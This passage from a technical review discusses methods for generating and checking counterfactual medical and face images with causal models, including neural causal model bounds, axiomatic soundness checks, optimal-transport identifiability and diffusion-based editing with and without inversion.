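*Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a similar search to decide whether a question has a single answer. A neural causal model has one network per endogenous variable, connected as in a given causal diagram. Where the diagram shows confounding, the affected networks share a noise input, so the method does not need Pawlowski and colleagues' assumption of no confounding. The method trains two copies of the model to reproduce the data while making the counterfactual probability as high as possible in one copy and as low as possible in the other.

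In the party example, the first copy should give a probability of 1 that Bob would have come tonight if Ann had, and the second should give 8/9. The gap shows that the attendance rates and the diagram do not identify the answer. For how often Bob would come if the hosts always brought Ann, both copies should give 90%, and because they agree, 90% is the estimate.

The two answers are the sharp bounds if the networks can represent every model with that diagram and training finds the extremes. If training misses the extremes, the gap will be too small, and an unidentified quantity may look identified. With limited data, the two copies will rarely give exactly the same answer, so the analyst also has to choose how small a gap to treat as zero. The result also depends on the diagram being correct. If it omits head size, both copies could give the same wrong effect of brain volume.

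### Checks without a correct answer

Researchers usually have only one trained image model and no correct counterfactuals to compare its outputs with. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) proposes three checks based on properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model.

- **Composition.** Ask for the counterfactual with nothing changed. The original image should come back, even after many repetitions.
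- **Effectiveness.** Ask for a change, and measure the result. If the request was for larger ventricles, the new scan should have them.
- **Reversibility.** Change the age from 50 to 70 and then back to 50. If the true equation is invertible, this should restore the original scan.

Effectiveness is the hardest to measure because doing so usually requires another neural network to predict the attribute from the image. That network makes errors, and if two attributes are correlated in the data, it may use features of the wrong one.

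These checks can expose a bad model, but a wrong model can pass all of them. The ventricle model with the quarter turn returns the original scan when nothing is changed, and changing the age from 50 to 70 and back undoes the rotation exactly. Its scans for age 70 have the same distribution as real ones, so testing them with a network that estimates age would not reveal the error. It does as well on every check as the model that keeps the large ventricle on the left.

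High scores for composition and reversibility can be even less informative. Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* that a program that always returns the original image gets perfect scores for both.

### Moving the noise as little as possible

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) excludes the rotations by assuming a particular pairing of noise and outcomes. For each value of the causes, it requires the equation to turn the noise into the outcome in the way that minimizes the average squared distance between the two, which is called optimal transport. Yann Brenier proved that only one function does this under fairly general conditions.

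For the ventricles at age 70, the first model moves every point by 1 unit along each axis, an average squared distance of 2. Adding the quarter turn raises the average to 6. Optimal transport therefore selects the first model, and the large ventricle stays on the left.

The solution is also monotone in a sense that works in many dimensions. If u and u′ are two noise values, and f(u) and f(u′) the outcomes, then

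(f(u) − f(u′)) · (u − u′) ≥ 0,

so the outcomes never move apart in a direction opposed to that of the noise. In one dimension this is the familiar rule that more noise means a higher outcome. Unlike methods that treat the components one after another, it does not require putting the pixels in an order. However, the map from the actual to the counterfactual outcome combines two such functions, and an appendix concedes that it is monotone in this ordinary sense only under further conditions.

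The larger question is why the true mechanism would move noise as little as possible. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the answer is unique under their assumptions, which include no confounding and as many noise variables as pixels, but that answer is wrong if the true equation rotates the noise. The answer can also depend on the units used to measure distance and the distribution chosen for the noise, and neither choice can be determined from the data.

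On the hidden ellipses from the previous section, the flow with optimal transport cut the error from about 600% to 0.76% without using the third variable. But a flow of the same type without optimal transport had an error of only 2.3%, so most of the improvement did not come from optimal transport. Optimal transport mattered much more when the program could take only two computational steps (1.1% error with it, 34% without). The test also suits the method, because the true equations only stretch each coordinate by a positive factor, without rotating them.

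A program approximates optimal transport by drawing a batch of noise values and pairing them with a batch of images. It has to do this separately for each combination of causes. If it mixed young and old patients in one batch, some noise values would be paired mostly with old patients' images, and the noise would no longer be independent of age.

Chest X-rays have no correct answer to compare against, so De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used the three checks. After they changed a patient's recorded race, a classifier's score for recognising the new race differed by 0.05 percentage points from its score on real X-rays, compared with 8.6 points for an earlier method. When they changed age, their method did slightly worse than the earlier one. They say that such results are not evidence of causal validity.

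### Changing the scan without recovering its noise

Many researchers now start from a large image generator trained by others, which turns noise into an image in small steps, guided by a description of the intended image. To get a counterfactual, they run the steps backwards from the real image to find its noise, change the description, and run the steps forwards again.

Vishnubhatla and colleagues argue that running a generator backwards, called inversion, differs from abduction. Abduction infers the exogenous variables of a stated causal model, whereas inversion finds some noise from which the generator would reproduce the image. If the generator was never trained as part of a causal model, there is no guarantee that this noise should stay fixed when the causes change.

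They therefore test a method from image editing that skips inversion. It still uses structural equations to compute the new brain and ventricle volumes. It then starts from the real scan and, at each step, mixes in fresh noise and computes which way the generator would move the image under the old volumes and under the new ones. It shifts the scan by the difference between these two movements, averaged over several draws of noise. If the old and new volumes are the same, the difference is zero and the generator's representation of the scan does not change.

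The two methods were compared on brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. Each method had to produce images with very large ventricles for 91 people, with three slices per person. Both used the same generator.

| | With inversion | Without inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested change achieved | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| Difference from the original after making and undoing the change | 0.4345 | 0.0470 |
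| Unstable results | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

The difference in the second row is a standard measure of how unlike two images look, where 0 means identical. Inversion scores much worse, but a method that makes only about half of the requested change has less to undo.

Which method works better depends on the generator and the requested change. With a general-purpose generator and photographs of celebrities, both methods were about equally good at changing whether a person looked young, but the one without inversion altered the rest of the picture far less. It had almost no effect on whether a person was bald. With a smaller generator that Vishnubhatla and colleagues trained themselves, the method without inversion was more effective on all four attributes for the same amount of computation.

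That smaller generator also often produced similar-looking faces for different people. The measurements did not reveal this fault, because the faces had the requested attribute and were about as far from the originals as one would expect of a real counterfactual.

For age, there is a better test than such measurements. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest using a second scan of the same person a few years later as an approximate counterfactual. In the made-up example, scanning the same people at 50 and at 70 would show whether large left ventricles turn into large right ones, which can't be learned from single scans of different people. The test is approximate because illnesses and injuries between the scans change the exogenous values. It doesn't work for sex or brain volume, because a later scan does not show what the scan would have been if either had been different from the start.
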